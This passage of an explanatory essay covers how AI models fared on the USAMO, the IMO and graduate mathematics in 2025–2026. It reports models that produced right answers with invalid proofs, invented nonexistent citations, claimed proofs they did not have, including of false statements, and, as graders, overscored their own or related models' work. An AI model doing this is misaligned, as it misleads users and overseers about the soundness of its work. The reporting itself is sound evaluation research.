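If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right solution and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

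Solutions in which the model tests a result or abandons a bad approach reach the right answer more often, so training makes these habits more common without anyone having to show the model how to check its work. In Dziri and colleagues' formula for long calculations, this would increase c, the chance of recovering from a mistake.

The effect is clear on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying competition for the USAMO. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and blind guesses almost never succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 papers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary model with the same initial training, scored 39.2%, and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. *MathArena* (2025) found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, but that probably explains little of the gap between R1 and V3, which share so much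 training data.

The program that assigns the rewards does not check the working. Every token in a solution gets the same A, so when a solution reaches the right answer despite a false step, training reinforces that step along with the sound ones.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO illustrates how far apart an answer and a proof can be. Take row n of Pascal's triangle, raise each of its n + 1 numbers to the power k, add them up and divide by n + 1. For which positive whole numbers k is the result a whole number for every n? Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, which gives

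(2 + 2ᵏ) / 3.

This is a whole number only when k is even, so one row rules out every odd k. For k = 2, the first few rows give 1, 2, 5 and 14. After trying a few more cases, most people would correctly guess that every even k works. That guess would get full marks on a test that grades only the final answer. The hard part is proving that every even k works, and training on final answers doesn't directly reward a model for the proof.

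### Six new problems

The USAMO consists of six proof problems, set over two days and worth 7 points each. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues began testing models within hours of the problems' release, before any company could have trained on them. In the prompt, they told the model that human judges would grade its proof and that it should not skip important steps. Each model tried every problem four times.

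Each of the four graders had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the graders wrote one based on solutions from an online forum, which they checked first. They also gave points for valid approaches that the scheme didn't cover. The table shows each model's average score over its four attempts.

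| Model | Developer | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | DeepSeek | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Flash-Thinking | Google | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
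| Claude 3.7 | Anthropic | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ | Alibaba | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The companies released the top four models after the problems had become public. Petrov and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as available earlier, but the version they tested is dated 25 March, a few days after the contest. Contamination is unlikely to have helped Gemini after so few days. It is harder to rule out for the May version of R1, although that model scored nothing on three of the six problems. Many of the same researchers later reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) that the best model released before the problems were public scored just below 5%.

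Six problems are enough to clearly separate the top four models from most of the others, but too few to rank the models within either group. Spending more didn't help much. Four runs of o1-pro through the exam cost $228 and averaged 1.2 points out of 42, the same average as QwQ's four runs, which cost $0.42.

Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Problem 1 is to show that if n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than a given number d. For example, when n = 11 the base is 22, and

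11³ = 1331 = 2·22² + 16·22 + 11,

so the digits are 2, 16 and 11. To find the digit that goes with (2n)ⁱ, one can take the remainder when nᵏ⁻ⁱ is divided by 2ⁱ⁺¹n, then divide that remainder by 2ⁱ and round down. The remainder is a multiple of n because both numbers are. It is also odd, so it can't be zero and must be at least n. The digit is therefore at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down. There are only k digits, so i is at most k − 1, and all of them exceed d once n is large enough.

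This argument is short but has one awkward step. That step, swapping the order of rounding and taking remainders, was worth 3 of the 7 points. Of the 168 solutions from the seven lower-scoring models, only one got full marks, a solution to this problem by Grok 3.

### How the proofs failed

For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first serious mistake, most often faulty logic such as an unjustified step. Some models, o3-mini in particular, called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. A model also tended to use the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. On Problem 3, about a game between Alice and Bob, most models argued that Bob should win, although Alice has a winning strategy.

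Other proofs drew a general conclusion from one case. Problem 2 asks for a proof that polynomials with a certain property have at least one root that is not a real number. Flash-Thinking assumed that all the roots were real, chose 1, 2, 3, …, n as an example, and found a contradiction because the product

(x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − k)

has no zero coefficients. It then declared the result proved for every polynomial. But positive roots are the easy case. With roots 1 and −1, the product is (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, in which the x term has vanished. A proof has to deal with this kind of cancellation, and the example avoided it.

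Gemini 2.5 Pro often invented citations when it was stuck. In Problem 6, n people with different tastes share a circle of cupcakes. Each person can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, with each group worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets a share worth at least 1 to them. In all four attempts, Gemini cited works that the graders could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title.

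The lemma Gemini attributed to that paper is the problem without the condition that the cupcakes in each group be neighbours. It would settle the problem immediately if true, but it is false for three or more people. A reader who trusted the citation would have accepted a false theorem as well as an incomplete proof.

Some mistakes look like direct effects of training on boxed answers. On Problem 5, QwQ concluded that the expression is always an integer exactly when k is even. It then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer, although the prompt contained no such instruction, and that "the minimal solution is typically expected", and boxed the number 2. In one attempt at the cupcake proof, Flash-Thinking wrote that the argument needed more work, then gave its final answer as "Yes". Gemini once put an entire proof in a box.

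Arithmetic and algebra were now mostly sound, even though the models had no calculator. The original DeepSeek-R1 was the weakest at both. In Problem 5 it tried k = 4 on row 7, got a sum of 1,894,391, and rejected k = 4 because that number is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. R1 could have caught the error without redoing the calculation, because row 7 has eight entries and reads the same in both directions, so its sum must be even. The May version of R1 made no critical calculation errors.

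The models relied on this skill in Problem 4, a geometry problem. Nine of the 44 solutions were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations. In the problem, the altitudes of an acute triangle ABC meet at H, F is the foot of the altitude from C, and P is the reflection of H across the line BC. The task is to prove that the circle through A, F and P cuts the line BC at two points equally far from C.

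A short proof measures positions along BC, with C at 0, D at d, B at b and the two intersection points at x and y. When a line through a fixed point cuts a circle twice, the product of the two signed distances from the point doesn't depend on the line. Applying this at B and at D, along with standard facts about altitudes, gives

(b − x)(b − y) = b(b − d) and (d − x)(d − y) = −d(b − d).

Expanding both equations and subtracting gives (b − d)(x + y) = 0, so y = −x. Petrov and colleagues worry that brute-force calculation rarely works on harder problems and explains little about the geometry. The method is still valid, and the nine solutions that used it successfully were correct proofs.

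Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always claimed to have solved it, as ChatGPT did in GHOSTS. The graders noted only two exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that such training methods may not be enough for tasks that require precise logic. The unnecessary boxes are good evidence that the training had side effects. It is less clear that the training caused the faulty logic, because graders had found the same faults in ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023. Training on final answers removed many of the arithmetic mistakes that led to wrong answers, but it may have failed to remove these faults in logic.

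### Right answers with wrong proofs

The USAMO has too few questions with a final answer to show how often models gave a right answer with a bad proof. A study from the following month, *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. It used 455 problems from the 2009–2023 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, from which the organisers choose each year's exam. Seven evaluators, all with an olympiad medal or doctoral-level training, judged solutions by five reasoning models.

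DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct, followed by o3-mini at 3.3% and o1 at 1.9%. Neither o1-mini nor Gemini 2.0 produced any correct solutions. These problems had been public for years, so contamination could only have raised the scores.

On problems with a definite final answer, the same models looked far better.

| Model | Right final answer | Share of those with a correct solution |
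|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The samples may have been small. The figures for o3-mini are consistent with 14 right answers out of 29, with correct solutions for 2 of those 14. No whole number of problems out of 455 gives 3.8%, so DeepSeek-R1 was apparently graded on only part of the collection. But even with small samples, the gap between answers and proofs is too large to be chance.

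Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a problem about functions on the real numbers. One has to find every f for which

f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y).

Substituting f(x) = kx makes both sides equal to k(x² − y²), so these functions work. In the illustration, the model stops there. It has the right answer but hasn't shown that no other function works.

Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x·f(x). The original condition then becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²), which implies that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. We can now write f((x + 1)²) in two ways. It equals (x + 1)·f(x + 1), or (x + 1)(f(x) + f(1)). It also equals f(x²) + 2f(x) + f(1), or x·f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1). Equating the two gives f(x) = x·f(1), so every solution has the form f(x) = kx.

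The evaluators found that models relied more on trial and error, and more often generalized from a few examples, on problems with a final answer. On pure proof problems, models more often invented facts or proposed a method without justifying it. Invented facts were the most common fault in four of the five models. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training on final answers is the cause, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

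### Language models as graders

A program that could reliably mark proofs would make tests much cheaper, and companies could also use it in training to reward sound arguments. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade the USAMO solutions, giving each model the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. The table gives total scores out of 42 for some of the solvers.

| Solutions by | Human graders | Graded by o3-mini | Graded by Claude 3.7 | Graded by o4-mini |
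|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the human graders had, and it ranked QwQ first among the eleven models. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones but favoured OpenAI's models. In the full results, they exceeded the human marks by an average of 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 points for the other seven. The human graders found that OpenAI's models wrote more clearly than most of the others, so o4-mini may have been rewarding clear presentation rather than recognising solutions from related models.

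Mahdavi and colleagues gave their models the simpler task of judging whether a solution was correct. Half of the solutions were correct and came from an online forum, and the other half were written by models and contained an obvious fallacy. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones, while o1 accepted 31% and 39%. Most models rejected more than half of the correct solutions, so their errors were not only from being too lenient. When the models saw one solution of each kind and had to pick the correct one, they were right 46% to 57% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

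By October 2026 models had improved as graders, but they still missed subtle faults. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors designed to cost a chosen number of points. They measured agreement between two graders by

κ = 1 − (average squared difference in marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

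The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because it squares the differences between marks, one disagreement of four points counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one point. On 48 such solutions, agreement between two human experts was 0.76, and their marks were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Every model stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic marking in education, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution to compare against. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

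Ospanov and colleagues improved these results by making a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and repeatedly rates how fair one of the marks is. At round t, it looks at the mark with the highest value of

(average rating so far) + c·√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has already examined that mark and c is a constant. The second term gives neglected marks another chance. Compared with a majority vote over 16 separate gradings, this raised κ from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It still requires a correct solution, so it can't check the proof of a new theorem.

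### The 2026 olympiad

The low scores of March 2025 didn't last long. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (August 2025) recounts its writer's view that spring that o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for many of the USAMO problems, and that minor improvements might be enough. Google's Deep Think then solved one of the harder problems.

Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the test with the six problems of the 2026 USAMO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. Among models that anyone could download, DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 60.7% and Step 3.5 Flash scored 44.6%. All these scores exceed 30%, the best that Petrov and colleagues recorded on the 2025 exam. The two exams may differ in difficulty, but hardly by enough to explain a rise from under 5% to over 95%. The researchers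 have since retired the test because it no longer separates the best models.

This time, language models did the first round of marking. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded every solution. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, each model was given all three evaluations and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted. People then reviewed every solution. The table compares their final scores with the scores each model gave on its own.

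| Solutions by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4's totals almost exactly matched the reviewers'. Gemini and Claude both scored their own solutions too high, but Gemini overscored Claude's solutions by even more, so bias toward their own work does not fully explain the inflated scores.

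These results are much better than those of Ospanov and colleagues, for several possible reasons. A model's own mistakes may be easier to spot than errors an expert has planted in a correct proof. Totals can also match even if the individual marks differ. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations, so they did not work independently, and on the two geometry problems they assumed that the three judges had together found every fault. The marking schemes also mattered. Gemini drafted them, and the researchers had to rewrite most of them substantially because some rejected small variations on valid approaches.

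As in 2025, many models filled pages with algebra on the geometry problems, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 often left out important details. The reviewers found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow. OpenAI hasn't disclosed in detail how it trained these models, so their scores can't show whether training on final answers was enough or whether the company also had to reward sound proofs.

Even after models became better at finding proofs, they continued to claim proofs they did not have. In March 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues began asking models to prove plausible but false statements based on recent research papers, and the models regularly claimed to have proved them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13.8% on one version of this test. In August, the researchers gave a revised version to OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, and none of its 168 answers claimed to prove a false statement. It identified the statement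 as false in 77 answers and admitted in the other 91 that it could not prove it.

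## The International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the IMO. Four months earlier, no model released before that year's USAMO had reached 5% on it. The two systems each solved five of the six IMO problems, failing only on Problem 6, and scored 35 of the 42 points. Neither was available to the public, and the publicly available models did far worse on the same exam.

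### Two scores of 35

On each of two days, IMO contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that 630 students competed in 2025 and that the minimum score for a gold medal was 35 points. Only 26 students scored higher, and five of them had full marks.

OpenAI kept to the students' time limits and gave its model no tools or internet access. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google kept to the time limits too, and Simon Willison's blog post of the same title adds that Google's system worked without tools or the internet. In 2024, two older Google systems scored 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.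 The 2025 systems read the official problems and wrote ordinary mathematical prose.

Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, which the company also posted online. IMO coordinators, the officials who mark the students' work, marked Google's by the same criteria they use for students. Evan Chen, a coordinator that year, describes the marking process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), posted under the name vEnhance. Before the exam, the organisers write a marking scheme that sets how many points each typical kind of progress earns. Coordinators and team leaders then go through each country's solutions.

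Google's score therefore has better support than OpenAI's, although anyone can check the proofs that OpenAI posted. Even official grading covers only the answers. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation cannot validate "the amount of compute used or whether there was any human involvement".

Both systems had advantages over the models then on sale. Google's worked on several solutions in parallel and could combine them. Google had also trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general advice about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI let its model work for hours, while earlier ones had worked for minutes. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people on OpenAI's team, said that reasoning models had previously been best at tasks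 with easily checked results, and that the project had developed ways to grade work that has no single right answer. Training that checks only a final boxed answer doesn't provide this kind of feedback. Neither company has published enough to show how much each change contributed.

### The easiest problem and the hardest

Epoch AI argued that the two gold medals showed little about new abilities, because the exam's difficulty was unusually lopsided. On a difficulty scale that Chen maintains, the five solved problems rate between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 rates 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and one of Google's 2024 systems had solved an IMO problem rated 40. Epoch AI thought the real advance was reliability, since each system could submit only one answer per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. This was a large change from the USAMO,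 where models often had useful ideas but rarely a complete proof.

Problem 1 was the easiest for people. It involves a triangle of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, and n different lines that together cover all the points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny when n is at least 3.

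Each side of the triangle contains n points, so the boundary contains 3n − 3. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary at most twice. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. So one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3, and a short check of that case shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

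Both gold-medal systems made this reduction, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that a person can see in a picture. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition.

Problem 6 is about placing rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest possible number of tiles? If the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal, each side of the diagonal takes 2024 tiles, or 4048 in total. On a 4 × 4 grid the same method takes six tiles, but five are enough. In this arrangement each letter is a tile and each dot an uncovered square:

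```
A  .  B  B
A  C  C  .
.  C  C  D
E  E  .  D
```

Larger versions of this pattern save far more, and the answer for the 2025 × 2025 grid is 2112. Finding the pattern is hard, and proving that nothing better exists is harder. Epoch AI inferred from the published scores that no language model had even found the correct answer.

OpenAI's model replied "no answer" to the problem it didn't solve rather than inventing a proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. Alexander Wei, who worked on the project with Hsu, told Scientific American that the team had noticed early on that the model could tell when it didn't know something. Models tested on the USAMO, however, had almost always claimed success. One refusal can't show how reliably OpenAI's model recognised its limits, and it had no reason to refuse the five problems it solved.

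### Public models on the same paper

*MathArena* tested six public models on the 2025 problems. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. Two people then graded the winner. The table shows averages over four such answers.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1, May version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
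| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

None of these models would have won a bronze medal, which required 19 points, even though GPT-5 came out after the contest. The models did badly even on Problem 1. Grok 4 often gave a bare answer with no explanation. Gemini still cited theorems that don't exist, though less often than on the USAMO.

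Selection had already raised these scores considerably. One grader looked at some proofs that had not gone through the tournament and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it (*MathArena*). But a tournament can only pick the best of the existing proofs, so if all 32 have a gap, the winner will have one too.

### Checking and revising

A method that repairs proofs did much better with the same models. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a proof, look for faults in it and revise it repeatedly. The model had no web search, code or other tools. The procedure has six steps:

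1. The model writes a solution. The prompt tells it that a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a failure, and that it should present partial results if it can't finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. In the role of a grader, the model checks the solution line by line and writes a list of faults. It may not fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes unjustified complaints.
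5. The model revises the solution, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts the solution if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up.

Step 2 is there partly because Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of hidden reasoning per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens. A second request gave it more tokens to continue.

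The checker has to distinguish two kinds of fault. A critical error breaks the argument. One example in the prompt is the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. After such an error, the checker skips everything that depends on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient reason. The checker assumes such a step is true and examines the rest, so that one missing reason doesn't hide later mistakes.

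Repeating the check makes up for an unreliable checker. If each check has an even chance of catching a certain error, and the checks are independent, the error survives five of them with probability

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

The drawback is that a correct proof must also pass five times. If each check wrongly rejects it 10% of the time, it passes all five only 59% of the time. The objections may still lead to a clearer version. The checks are also not really independent, because the same model wrote the proof and may miss the same errors when checking it. Huang and Yang had the impression that the checker seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

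Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved Problems 1 to 5 with this procedure. In the first experiments, Gemini had hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, but needed more computation. Huang and Yang give the success rate as 85.7%, although five problems out of six is 83.3%.

The comparison with the tournament scores isn't entirely fair. Huang and Yang reran the procedure until it produced a solution, and don't report how many runs that took. Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the result, although the paper prints the proofs in full.

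The MathArena team soon ran a better test, using the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. This contest took place after Huang and Yang released their code, so they could not have tuned it to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among the 434 participants. With the procedure it scored 94.5%, enough for third place.

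The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so Gemini must already have been able to produce the ideas in those proofs. Some of the models' failures on the USAMO that spring probably happened because a single reply gave them little chance to finish and check an argument. The result also suggests that Google's extra training wasn't needed to solve the five easier IMO problems.

Revision did not help with Problem 6, where all three models failed. Gemini found the arrangement with 4048 tiles and tried to prove that no smaller number works. Its argument depended on the claim that each tile lies either entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right. Tile C in the 4 × 4 example refutes this, since it lies to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. Adding detail could not have fixed the proof, because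 a smaller number of tiles is possible.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, where seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for their AI systems, Huawei for Celia and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) for dots-note-3.0. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers by a deadline.

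According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said that the test allowed no human intervention and that the company had sent the solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. It called its result the first perfect score by a language model under the official process. Huawei praised Celia's problem-solving across several fields of mathematics, but news reports gave little detail about how the system worked.

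dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of a family of three models, as Richard Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That could suggest that a fairly small model can now solve every IMO problem by itself. But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that the certified score of 42 belongs to a special branch of the model, running inside a program built for the purpose. The program had the model generate proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. This resembles Huang and Yang's procedure, except that theirs used no tools. The version that people can download is not the system that earned the score.

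Other models were also tested on the 2026 paper outside the official process. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models by Cline, the maker of a coding agent. Perfect scores by leading models had already been widely covered, so Cline looked for the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. Each model tried each problem once, and the graders did not know which model had written which proof.

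The winner was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download. It scored 30 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff and well above the students' median of 16. Its run cost 12 cents, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. A year earlier, GPT-5 had averaged 16 points on the 2025 paper at about $54 per attempt. With a one-point margin, a single run and unofficial graders, DeepSeek could easily have fallen below the cutoff on a second attempt, but the fall in price is far too large for grading errors to explain.

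### The blackboard problem of 2026

Problem 1 of the 2026 paper resembles the blackboard problem that ChatGPT had failed to solve for GHOSTS in 2023. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives the official wording and a short solution. A blackboard has 2026 integers on it, all greater than 1. In each move, Confucius chooses two numbers m and n that are both greater than 1 and replaces them with

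gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) / gcd(m, n).

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. Contestants had to prove that after finitely many moves exactly one number M is greater than 1, and that M does not depend on Confucius's choices.

Suppose two of the numbers are 12 and 18. Their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move replaces them with 6 and 36/6 = 6. The gcd and lcm of 6 and 6 are both 6, so the next move leaves 6 and 1.

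The proof that the moves must end uses the product of all the numbers on the board. Each move replaces m and n with two numbers whose product is lcm(m, n), which equals mn/gcd(m, n). If the gcd is more than 1, the product of all the numbers falls. If the gcd is 1, that product stays the same, but m and n become 1 and mn, and no later move can change the new 1. The product is a positive whole number that never rises, so it can fall only finitely many times, and at most 2026 numbers can become 1. The moves therefore stop, which can happen only when at most one number is greater than 1. Every move leaves at least one number greater than 1, so exactly one remains.

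The second part requires an invariant, and the one that works becomes visible when each number is broken into primes. For 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3², the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1. In general, if a prime has exponents a and b in m and n, with a no larger than b, its exponent is a in the gcd and b in the lcm. Dividing subtracts the exponents, so a move changes

(a, b) into (a, b − a).

This is a step of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Any number that divides a and b also divides b − a, and any number that divides a and b − a also divides b. So the move doesn't change the gcd of the two exponents, or the gcd of that prime's exponents across the whole board.

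At the end, every number except M is 1 and has exponent 0, so the exponent in M must equal the gcd of the original exponents, whatever moves Confucius made. For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and the exponents of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have gcd 1, so M = 2 × 3 = 6.

M is not always the gcd of the starting numbers. Starting from 4 = 2² and 8 = 2³, the exponents go from (2, 3) to (2, 1), then (1, 1), then (1, 0), so M is 2, while gcd(4, 8) is 4. A solver who tried only 12 and 18 could easily guess that M is always the gcd.

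The problem mentions greatest common divisors, but not those of the exponents. In 2023 ChatGPT didn't find the comparable idea of adding reciprocals, and tried an induction that didn't work. A system that scored 42 in 2026 had to prove both parts of this problem and solve the other five.

Problem 3 from the same paper hides its main idea more thoroughly. Liu Bang marks up to n points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang Yu marks up to n more. They cut the stick at all the marks and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu Bang first. The question is how much of the stick Liu Bang can guarantee. The answer is

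2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1),

which he gets by making pieces in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ. For n = 1, he cuts the stick into 1/3 and 2/3. The best Xiang Yu can do is halve the longer piece, and Liu Bang then takes two of the three equal pieces.

The proof that Liu Bang can't do better uses all the groups that his n + 1 pieces can form, including the empty group. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, with total lengths between 0 and 1, so two of the totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). After removing any pieces that the two groups share, Xiang Yu cuts the groups so that their pieces match and halves the pieces outside them. Almost everything then comes in equal pairs, one piece for each player, so Liu Bang's lead is at most the difference between the two totals. Chen notes that a commonly proposed strategy, in which Xiang Yu keeps cutting the longest piece either in half or to match the second longest, does not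 always work.

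## University and research mathematics in 2026

Of the textbook files in GHOSTS, GPT-4 failed only the exercises from the second chapter of Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, which a first-year graduate student might get as homework. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved or partly solved hundreds of open research problems. One had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with a mathematician's guidance.

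### Graduate exercises

Researchers have built new collections of problems at the level where GPT-4 failed. One part of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has 200 problems from undergraduate exams and textbooks. Another 45 come from graduate textbooks, a contest for university students and doctoral qualifying exams, which test whether a student knows enough to begin research. A model must write a complete proof, and a program trained on experts' marks grades it.

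*QEDBENCH* (2026) covers proofs at the late undergraduate and early graduate level, and tests both the language models that write proofs and those that grade them. Experts marked the proofs by hand and revised the marking schemes until these matched their judgement. One type of scheme allows a proof to omit any step that a specialist would find trivial.

Such a rule can change a score considerably. In Rudin's exercise on the compactness of A + B, for example, a specialist would accept without proof that the pairs (a, b) form a compact set, but an examiner in a first course might ask for the reason. GHOSTS graders sometimes took off a point for a thin explanation, so if a later model got higher marks under a more lenient scheme, some of the increase would come from the grading rather than from better mathematics.

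Lean rejects any proof with a missing step. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard. The company Axiom did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Both proofs depend on much mathematics beyond Rudin's exercises.

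People had already proved these two theorems, so the systems had published arguments to follow. The systems could also retry a step until Lean accepted it, whereas GHOSTS counted only a model's first reply. The formal proofs are good evidence that AI can handle graduate mathematics, but they don't show how often an AI's first answer to an exercise is right.

### FrontierMath

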